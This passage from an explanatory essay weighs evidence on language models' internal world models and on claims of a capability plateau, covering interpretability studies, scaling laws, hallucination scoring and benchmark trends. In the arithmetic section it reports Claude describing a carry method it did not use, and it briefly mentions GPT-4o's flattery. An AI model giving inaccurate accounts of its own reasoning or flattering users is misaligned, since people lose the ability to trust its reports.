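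The network's method of computing the board is less impressive. One neuron, for example, applies a rule to a single part of the board. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on the colors of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. It also doesn't apply to the same arrangement anywhere else on the board. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 found many such neurons and guessed that Othello-GPT works by adding up many local rules, though they couldn't rule out a tidier method alongside them.

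A person would keep track of the game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT would need about 60 layers to do this, and it has only eight. Many local rules may be close to the best that a network this shallow can do. Nanda's team also found that late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. Editing its internal board still changed its predictions even then, so it seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

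The no-model claim is therefore false for Othello-GPT. The network represents the discs and uses that representation to make its predictions, even though the way it computes the representation is messy. But Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world and is often wrong about what it does describe.

### Tracing the steps in Claude

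In March 2025 Anthropic published evidence from a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released the previous October.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons with up to 30 million units, called features. Only about a hundred features are active at any one token. The researchers labeled the features by reading passages that activate them. One feature might stand for Texas, for example, and another for words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others and drew a simplified diagram of the route from the prompt to the next token.

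The diagram describes the substitute, not Claude itself. In a test on a smaller model, with the easiest tokens excluded, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only half of the time. The researchers add correction terms that make the two agree exactly on the prompt they are studying, but the two could still reach the same answer in different ways. They therefore treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activity in Claude itself.

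When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Claude now answered "Sacramento". An intermediate step that represents the state can explain that answer, but a memorized sentence linking Dallas to Austin can't.

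Claude chooses one token at a time, but it evidently prepares for later ones when it writes rhyming verse. The researchers had expected it to improvise. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote towards "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one case, inserting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which may mean that the features stand for the animal as well as the word.

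Another experiment separated meanings from words more clearly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features in all three. They then replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in each language. If Claude's activity tracked only which words tend to appear together, features taken from English should not have worked in Chinese.

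These examples show that certain mechanisms exist, and the researchers say they selected them. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. Some edits had to be unnaturally strong. Replacing "antonym" with "synonym" took six times the normal activity. Other edits failed. Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays, and features for unfamiliar names seemed to contribute to that refusal. But when the researchers activated those features in a question about Michael Jordan, Claude didn't refuse. The diagrams also leave out how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. A successful edit therefore supports the part of the diagram it tests but provides little evidence about the rest of the model.

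Anthropic was studying its own product, but university researchers have also found organized steps in other companies' models. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four open models on small logic problems. For example, if A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B", then C is true. If B is true instead, C is false. The researchers ran both versions and copied activations from the first into the second to see where they affected the answer. They also replaced the activations for each part of a problem with an average. The given facts mattered most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. This order persisted when the formula came before the facts, so the models weren't just processing the parts in the order they appeared.

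The study covers only problems that a model got right in both versions, so it doesn't show what goes wrong when a model fails. The best model got both versions right for about 77% of problems and Mistral-7B for 35%. Random guessing would do so for 25%, so some of Mistral's successes may have been luck.

### Addition by rough rules

Critics find more support in the way models do arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, children learn to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 in 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude instead uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digit in a stored table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together give the exact sum.

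When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, but they found no sign that it had done this. Claude's training text is full of explanations of how people add, and it had learned to produce such explanations separately from learning to add. A model's account of its own working can therefore be fluent, sensible and wrong, which is the kind of illusion that people who raise the card-trick objection warn about. This is a reason to be skeptical when a model claims to have reasoned carefully, but the sum is still correct.

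*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each cover some of the cases. It attributes these rules to individual neurons. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6, and the number tokens it promotes most strongly include "5" and "05". No such neuron could do a sum alone, but many of them together can make the right answer the most probable one.

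This is a serious objection to the idea that models have discovered the general method of addition. A person who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, whereas a set of rules may stop working outside the range where the model learned them, as GPT-3's multiplication did. The same evidence is weaker support for the recall claim, because such rules also work on new sums. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so a rule for one pair applies to 100 different sums.

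Claude also uses the digit table in text that doesn't look like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when Claude was about to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" entry with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could also use in citations, which is more than memorizing a list of sums but less than understanding the method taught in school.

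### Impossible streets and missing gravity

The best-known evidence against internal models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and his colleagues. They trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, northwest and northeast.

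Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the network's routes implied. They started from Manhattan's real intersections and added a new street only when no real street fit the route. Although this method favored the network, the map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. They also added errors to real routes, to check that a network with the right map wouldn't produce a similar result by making a few mistakes. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

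Their method reconstructs the map from the network's output, as the Apple researchers did with reasoning. But a driver with a perfect map who is mistaken about which corner he is on will try to turn where there is no street, and anyone who draws a map from his turns alone will have to invent one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes errors in the map from errors in using it, and tests the distinction with interventions. It reports that the taxi network contains an accurate map and uses it to navigate, and that the bad routes come from how the network locates and guides itself within the map.

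If this holds up, the taxi network is no longer an example of good prediction without an internal model. The finding was published only in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Vafa and colleagues' result would still matter in practice, because a passenger would get just as lost if the model had an accurate map but couldn't use it.

Their second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), is harder to answer in this way. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets and asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

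F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The network predicted the paths very accurately, but that alone can't show whether it had learned the law, because other methods can predict the same paths.

Vafa and colleagues therefore examined how the network extrapolates from a few new examples. Many rules can fit a few data points, so the rule a system favors indicates what it already assumes. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples of forces to predict others correctly. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and the formula it found for the network's force predictions was nonsense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that gravitational forces did not emerge even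 with 20 billion tokens of training data, and treats the reason as an open question.

The failure to learn Newton's law is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying cause. It also matters in practice, because models that did better on this kind of test also did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depended on the same laws. But a network can have a model of planetary motion without having learned Newton's law. Johannes Kepler had one in the early 17th century, when he described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that prediction leads a network to the deepest explanation of its data than against the claim that the network represents positions and paths.

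### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

The Othello, taxi and planet studies all used closed systems with exact rules. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, October 7, 2026) reports a study of ordinary situations. The researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems with two possible answers. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move the painting. Both people and models did better on this kind of problem when it mentioned a city such as Chicago instead of a painting.

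People averaged only 71%. A second group tended to make the same mistakes when they saw a problem again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers, so the errors weren't just inattention. Small changes in wording had large effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They compared problems that differed in a relation, such as "north" and "south", with problems that differed only in content, such as "painting" and "mountain". They copied each head's activity from one version of a problem into another and measured which kind of change affected the answer more. They found that some heads mainly tracked the relation and others the content.

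Next, they switched off heads of each kind in Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched people's. When they switched off content-sensitive heads, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off heads that tracked relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the model gives human-like answers because it matches patterns, and that people probably do much the same. They also found some abstract representations in the models.

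The intervention shows that the resemblance to people depends on the content-sensitive heads. It is weaker evidence that those heads do most of the reasoning, because they tend to be in earlier layers, where removing them disturbs more of the later computation. Removing random heads from across the network only partly controls for this. Some of the problems are also slightly unfair. A reader told that there is stew on the table and that Ali has turned on the stove may reasonably assume that the stove is mentioned because the stew will be heated.

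Still, the study weakens a common argument from critics, that a model isn't really reasoning if changing an irrelevant detail changes its answer, as happened with the kiwis. By that standard, the people who gave different answers for coffee and stew weren't reasoning either. The study doesn't settle whether this kind of pattern matching can amount to understanding.

The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. Their answers resembled people's less closely because the models avoided mistakes that people made. These models may rely more on abstract structure, or they may have learned better patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan could not determine which because they could not inspect the models' internal activity.

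## Why a plateau was expected after GPT-4

The ceiling claim doesn't depend on what happens inside a model. A network might represent Othello boards or plan rhymes and still stop improving because the next improvement costs too much or there is no more text to train on. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people expected gains to level off for reasons like these, and some of their arguments were good.

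### What the scaling laws predict

The best argument for a plateau comes from the same research that encouraged companies to build large models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI reported that prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of text and the amount of computation in training (compute, for short). The error measure is the sum of logarithms that pretraining maximizes, averaged over n tokens and with its sign reversed:

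L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)

If C is the compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results, then

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

The exponent is very small, so ten times the compute reduces the error by only 11% (a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89). Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. The table below starts from a hypothetical model whose error is 2, meaning that it typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%.

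| Compute | Error | Fall in error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | – | 13.5% |
| 10× | 1.78 | 11% | 17% |
| 100× | 1.59 | 21% | 20% |
| 10,000× | 1.26 | 37% | 28% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.00 | 50% | 37% |

These are diminishing returns. If a training run costs $100 million, then at the same prices the next 11% reduction in error costs $1 billion, and the one after that costs $10 billion. Cheaper chips and better training methods reduce the cost, but each step still takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Under the formula, though, the error keeps falling as compute grows, with no abrupt stop, at least until it approaches the minimum set by the part of human writing that nobody could predict.

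The formula also doesn't predict what a model with an 11% lower error will be able to do. Marcus made this point in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), objecting that getting better at predicting words isn't the same as comprehending them. He added that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had.

He was right that prediction and ability don't always improve together, but either can improve without the other. A model can lower its average error by learning thousands of obscure facts without reasoning any better. It can also gain a valuable skill that barely affects the average. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, raising its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The error on them falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only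 0.0045, or about 0.2% if the average was 2. Long tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi, also exaggerate small differences.

### A limited supply of text

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and a common rule of thumb is to increase both by the same factor. Under that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the text, and the millionfold increase that halves the error requires a thousand times.

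That much text probably doesn't exist. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Twenty times as much text would support about 400 times the compute, which would lower the error by 26% under the 2020 formula. This calculation is very rough, since the estimate of the stock could be off by a factor of three either way, but it shows why people expected developers to run out of text before they ran out of money.

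Developers can train on the same text several times, on images and video, or on text that models write. A model can't learn a fact it lacks by training on its own guesses, and doing so may well entrench its mistakes. But where a program can check the answers, developers can discard the wrong ones and keep correct solutions that no person ever wrote. The supply of training data then depends on how many problems and checking programs people can make, rather than on how much they have published. The argument about running out of text therefore seems sound for ordinary prose, but much less so for mathematics and code.

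### Why models guess

Another argument for a plateau is about reliability. Models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. In *CONFIRMED* (2024), Marcus wrote that there is "no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that have only the statistics of language and no explicit representation of facts. If he is right, a bigger model will still make errors, though more fluently.

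Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues agree with part of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four work at OpenAI, so they have an interest in the problem being fixable, but most of their argument is mathematics that anyone can check. They compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier. They show that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging.

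For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, no pattern helps a model tell a correct answer from a wrong one. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An open model was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

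Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring rules discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is more than zero, so a developer who wants a high score ends up with a model that guesses, as students do in multiple-choice exams.

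Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline to answer, while one that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer.

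When OpenAI announced the paper, it gave an example from SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. Ordinary scoring puts the older model slightly ahead. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, the scores would be −51 and −4.

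The newer model gave no more correct answers than the older one. It mostly stopped guessing, and it was still wrong more often than right. But the comparison shows that developers can change the error rate a great deal without replacing the underlying method. Marcus seems to be right about where the errors start and too pessimistic about what can be done about them. The remedy is harder to apply to a legal brief or a medical history, where one answer may contain fifty separate claims and there is no answer key to score them against.

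### The predictions, from 2022 to 2025

Marcus made the best-known forecast in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when he wrote in Nautilus that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which extra size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbols, explicit codes that a program handles by rule, as in algebra. His example was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game with a new dungeon every time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

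The replies were impolite. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and that Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, had insisted there was no wall.

GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's 2022 essay. Even Newport, who argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) for a later plateau, attributes GPT-4's improvement to a larger network and more text. Marcus's essay was therefore wrong as a forecast about the following year, though he had hedged it with "may" and "perhaps". By November 2024, he was describing its central point as the claim that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations or abstraction. The essay does make a similar claim, which has held up better because it is about which faults would remain, not how fast models would improve.

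On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus listed seven predictions for GPT-4, which he reprinted and graded in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, 2025). He had said the model would be "a bull in a china shop", would make stupid errors that nobody could fully anticipate, and wouldn't work predictably when connected to other software. He also predicted that scaling would "prove useful, but only to a point". Three years later, he judged almost all of this still true of GPT-4 and of hundreds of models since.

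Much of Marcus's prediction was still true, but he gave no numbers. A model that makes a stupid error in one answer out of ten and a model that makes one in a thousand both fit the prediction, though they are very different products. His forecast about other software also seemed doubtful by then. He wrote that models still didn't work reliably with outside tools, but also that they were already using plenty of them, including calculators and programs that run code.

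In April 2024, Marcus argued that a plateau might be near. The business professor Ethan Mollick had just claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (2024), Marcus correctly pointed out that the study Mollick relied on had measured how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Halving the compute needed is equivalent to doubling the compute available, which lowers the error by about 3% under the 2020 formula and is not a doubling of capability.

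The first support from inside the industry came that November. The investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that companies were adding chips at the same rate but not getting the improvements in intelligence. According to Futurism, the trade publication The Information then reported that OpenAI's researchers were disappointed by their next big model, known internally as Orion. Econlib quoted another press report that Orion did badly on coding questions it hadn't trained on and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns.

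These were leaks and one investor's remark, without published measurements, but several of them agreed. They also concerned only one way of improving a model. When Marcus announced that language models had "indeed reached a point of diminishing returns," he did not mention o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, and few people were excited. A week or so later Ruthenis, a skeptic, posted unusually specific forecasts in *A Bear Case* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI. He thought GPT-4.5 was only subtly better than GPT-4, mainly at writing, and predicted that "GPT-5 will be even less of an improvement on GPT-4.5". He expected the same of GPT-6, with "meaningless benchmark jumps, but nothing paradigm-shifting", even at 10,000 times the scale. He also made a version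 of the audience claim, saying that models seem clever when the reader is the one choosing a sensible interpretation.

He did not deny the scaling laws, and GPT-4.5 doesn't contradict them. OpenAI's version numbers loosely implied a hundredfold increase in compute for each whole number, so half a step would be about tenfold, for which the formula predicts 11% less error. A subtly better model was roughly consistent with that prediction. The people who had to revise their views were those who had expected each release to feel like the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

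GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was the high point for the plateau argument. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", and more than 4,000 users petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Newport asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". He compared pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it. In his account, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when larger training runs stopped producing better cars, the companies began tuning the ones they had. He thought tuning could yield better products but no more large leaps.

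He was largely right about how the method had changed, but his evidence that the change had made little difference was weaker, because it consisted mostly of people's reactions. The petition shows that people liked GPT-4o, the model that became notorious for flattery, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was as capable as GPT-5. If impressions are too unreliable to show that a model is intelligent, they can't show that models have stopped improving either. The timing probably also made GPT-5 look worse, because users compared it with reasoning models they had been using for months, whereas they had compared GPT-4 mainly with models from before ChatGPT's success.

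In November, Marcus called ChatGPT "a trillion dollar experiment that has failed". He also described unpublished results that AI researcher Niloofar Mireshghalleh had sent him on three benchmarks. Scores on a math test were still rising exponentially. A harder test about privacy and other people's beliefs showed slower, steadier progress, and a coding test, SWE-bench, had perhaps begun to level off. This difference fits the idea that models improve fastest where programs can check the answers. The leveling off in coding may be less meaningful, because if the scores came from SWE-bench Verified, the faulty tests that OpenAI later found would have limited even a very good programmer's score.

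### Gains after pretraining

The most important evidence against a plateau was OpenAI's o1. Earlier models used about the same amount of computation for every token and usually answered at once. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question exam for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. These figures are OpenAI's own, but outside tests and the results of later models confirmed that reasoning models were far better at such problems.

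The first of two changes was training on tasks whose solutions a program can check. A pretrained model may solve a hard problem in one attempt out of fifty. Training a model to imitate text doesn't particularly favor the correct attempt, because the other forty-nine look just as much like mathematics, but a checking program can identify it.

The second was more computation per answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working can try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. Developers can also run the model many times. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and a program can recognize a correct solution, then the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

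1 − 0.95^k

Ten attempts give 40% and fifty give 92%. Repeated attempts raise accuracy without a larger network or new training text, but every question takes more computation. Returns diminish here as well. When o1 answered each exam problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, its score rose only from 74% to 83%.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in late 2025 that three scaling laws now applied at once, to pretraining, later training and computation per answer. Marcus objected that Huang was confusing rising costs with rising benefits. That is a good objection to Huang, who sells the chips, because spending doesn't prove progress. Progress has to be judged by measuring what models can do, and Epoch AI's index of results across many benchmarks rose about as fast between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as in the year before GPT-5.

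Newport's forecast that large leaps were over therefore looks wrong for the year that followed it. *A Bear Case* is harder to judge. In it, Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and the most spectacular gains since have been in areas where verification is easy. Raschka wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers were still applying this kind of training mainly to math and code, and expected them to start scoring a model's explanations as well as its answers. The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't refute Ruthenis's prediction, because a program can check whether a player has won.

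He also predicted that models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the environments they trained in. That is much harder to reconcile with Astra's success at private games whose rules it had to discover, unless its practice games were very similar. He expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, but he conceded in *A Bear Case* that if it did, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Mathematics as a whole is certainly not solved, but the possibility no longer looks remote.

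### What the skeptics were objecting to

The skeptics can fairly claim to have been right about pretraining alone. They expected bigger models and more text to bring smaller and smaller visible gains, and by 2025 the companies were acting as if they agreed. Pretraining still mattered, because every reasoning model starts from a pretrained one, and a weak pretrained model would rarely produce a correct attempt to reward. But people who said in 2023 that scale was all anyone needed were wrong too.

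Whether the newer systems are what the skeptics objected to depends on the objection. Marcus defined scaling as adding data and compute "without making fundamental architectural changes". OpenAI's reasoning models fit that definition, since they still write one token after another and differ from earlier models mainly in how they are trained, so their progress counts against him. The objection that models only imitate human text no longer applies to them.

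Marcus can also claim some credit for the change. In 2022 he predicted that trustworthy general AI would need explicit tools for reasoning and planning, and a model that runs code to check its arithmetic is using such a tool. But he had in mind something more deliberately designed, with knowledge built in, and it's hard to say how much of that he would need to see before considering his prediction confirmed. The dispute is also harder to settle because the two sides had not agreed in 2022 on what counted as a language model.

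Opinion has changed faster than the technology. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes excitement about o1 and o3, then a year of skepticism, then many experts suddenly predicting an explosion of machine intelligence in early 2026. It thought AI had just become a bit more useful every month. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini had argued for wide margins of error on any forecast, which looks sensible after those swings.

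Some skeptics now base their argument on reliability instead of a plateau in scores. *Bits In, Bits Out* (2026) describes reliability as almost flat on many tasks even while benchmark results improve. Both can happen at once because a model can learn to do harder things without becoming more dependable at easy ones, as with the altered riddles. The claim about reliability is narrower than the one from 2022, but more important for many uses. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes another skeptical forecast, that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, though people will no doubt disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

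LeCun, who had mocked the idea of a wall, now doubts language models himself. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports him calling them "not a viable path" to human intelligence. In 2022 he was defending deep learning, and he still thinks another kind of deep learning may succeed, so his position hasn't quite reversed. Marcus still wants to combine deep learning with something else, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra was an artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. He had expected his forecasts for 2026 to be less accurate than those for 2025 because researchers had become more open to other approaches, which he called a happy reason.

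*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants LeCun and Marcus their premise and denies that it buys much time. Suppose that general intelligence does need an invention as important as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. The essay estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for when one knows only how long something has lasted so far. If a is the time since the last such invention, the chance of waiting longer than a further t years is

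a / (a + t)

Researchers introduced the transformer nine years earlier, in 2017, so there is an even chance of a successor within another nine years. The chance reaches 25% after three years, when 9/(9 + t) = 0.75. For an invention as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same calculation gives an even chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

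The rule is only a way of guessing from ignorance, and it can be far off. The essay's own list of inventions goes from multi-layer networks in 1967 straight to modern deep learning in 2010. Somebody applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of a breakthrough by 1985, 25 years before the next one on the list. The essay expects shorter gaps now because the field has vastly more researchers and money, but those don't guarantee that there is a good idea to find.

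The essay also argues that companies have little reason to look for a new method while spending on the current one still produces results, and that if it stops working, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have and progress will resume. The move from pretraining to reasoning models went roughly like that, but it was fairly easy because companies could keep the same networks and most of the same machinery. Replacing language models altogether might take much longer than a few months.

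## How fast capabilities have risen since 2022

By late 2026, researchers could check the ceiling claim against four years of measurements. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because the tests that challenged GPT-4 in 2023 are too easy for the models of 2026, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on tests that can tell those models apart. Researchers have therefore put many benchmarks on one scale and measured tasks by how long they take people.

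### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the first approach. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Suppose one model took tests A and B, and a later one took tests B and C. Their scores on B indicate how far apart the models are, and that indicates how much harder C is than A, although neither model took both. The index combines 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers worked on the paper, but Epoch runs the index independently.

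According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a program estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The program searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so newer models don't automatically score higher. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

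The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy. Epoch's example is a pair of benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. With those values, the formula gives these expected scores:

| Capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
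| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Going from 150 to 160 adds more than 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI, while going from 160 to 170 adds fewer than five. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would think progress had almost stopped, even though the models had improved by the same amount both times.

Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, came near the end of such a curve. According to QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier 14 months earlier, in July 2025. The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems, and the corrected version, described on Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43. Epoch published it in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

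The correction can explain only a little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored only about 9% on the rest. Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem unsolved by any AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

### The record since GPT-4

The table lists some of the models that set or shared the highest score on the index. The early values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the latest value in *The Epoch Brief*.

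| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 126.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

(Scores shift slightly as Epoch adds results. It also changed its statistical method in November 2026, which moved models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.)

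When Marcus argued in April 2024 that a plateau might be near, the best score had risen by only about one point in a year. By June it had risen 4.2 points in 15 months, or 3.4 points a year. Epoch later calculated that the best score had grown about 15 points a year after April 2024, 90% faster than before, so the earlier average must have been about 8. Growth just after GPT-4 was slower than that average, so people who saw a plateau at the time had real evidence for one. Part of the reason for the slow growth may be that GPT-4 was an unusually large advance and other companies needed time to match it.

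It didn't last, and the best score rose by 12.3 points between June and December 2024, largely because of o1. Marcus's announcement that November that models had reached diminishing returns came during this rise, one of the fastest in the table. GPT-5, which disappointed many people, scored 7.7 points above o1 eight months later. At 15 points a year the gain would have been 10, so its users were right that it fell a little short of the trend. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year.

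Claude Fable 5.2 was above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may now be speeding up its own development, but warn that Fable 5.2 is one data point.

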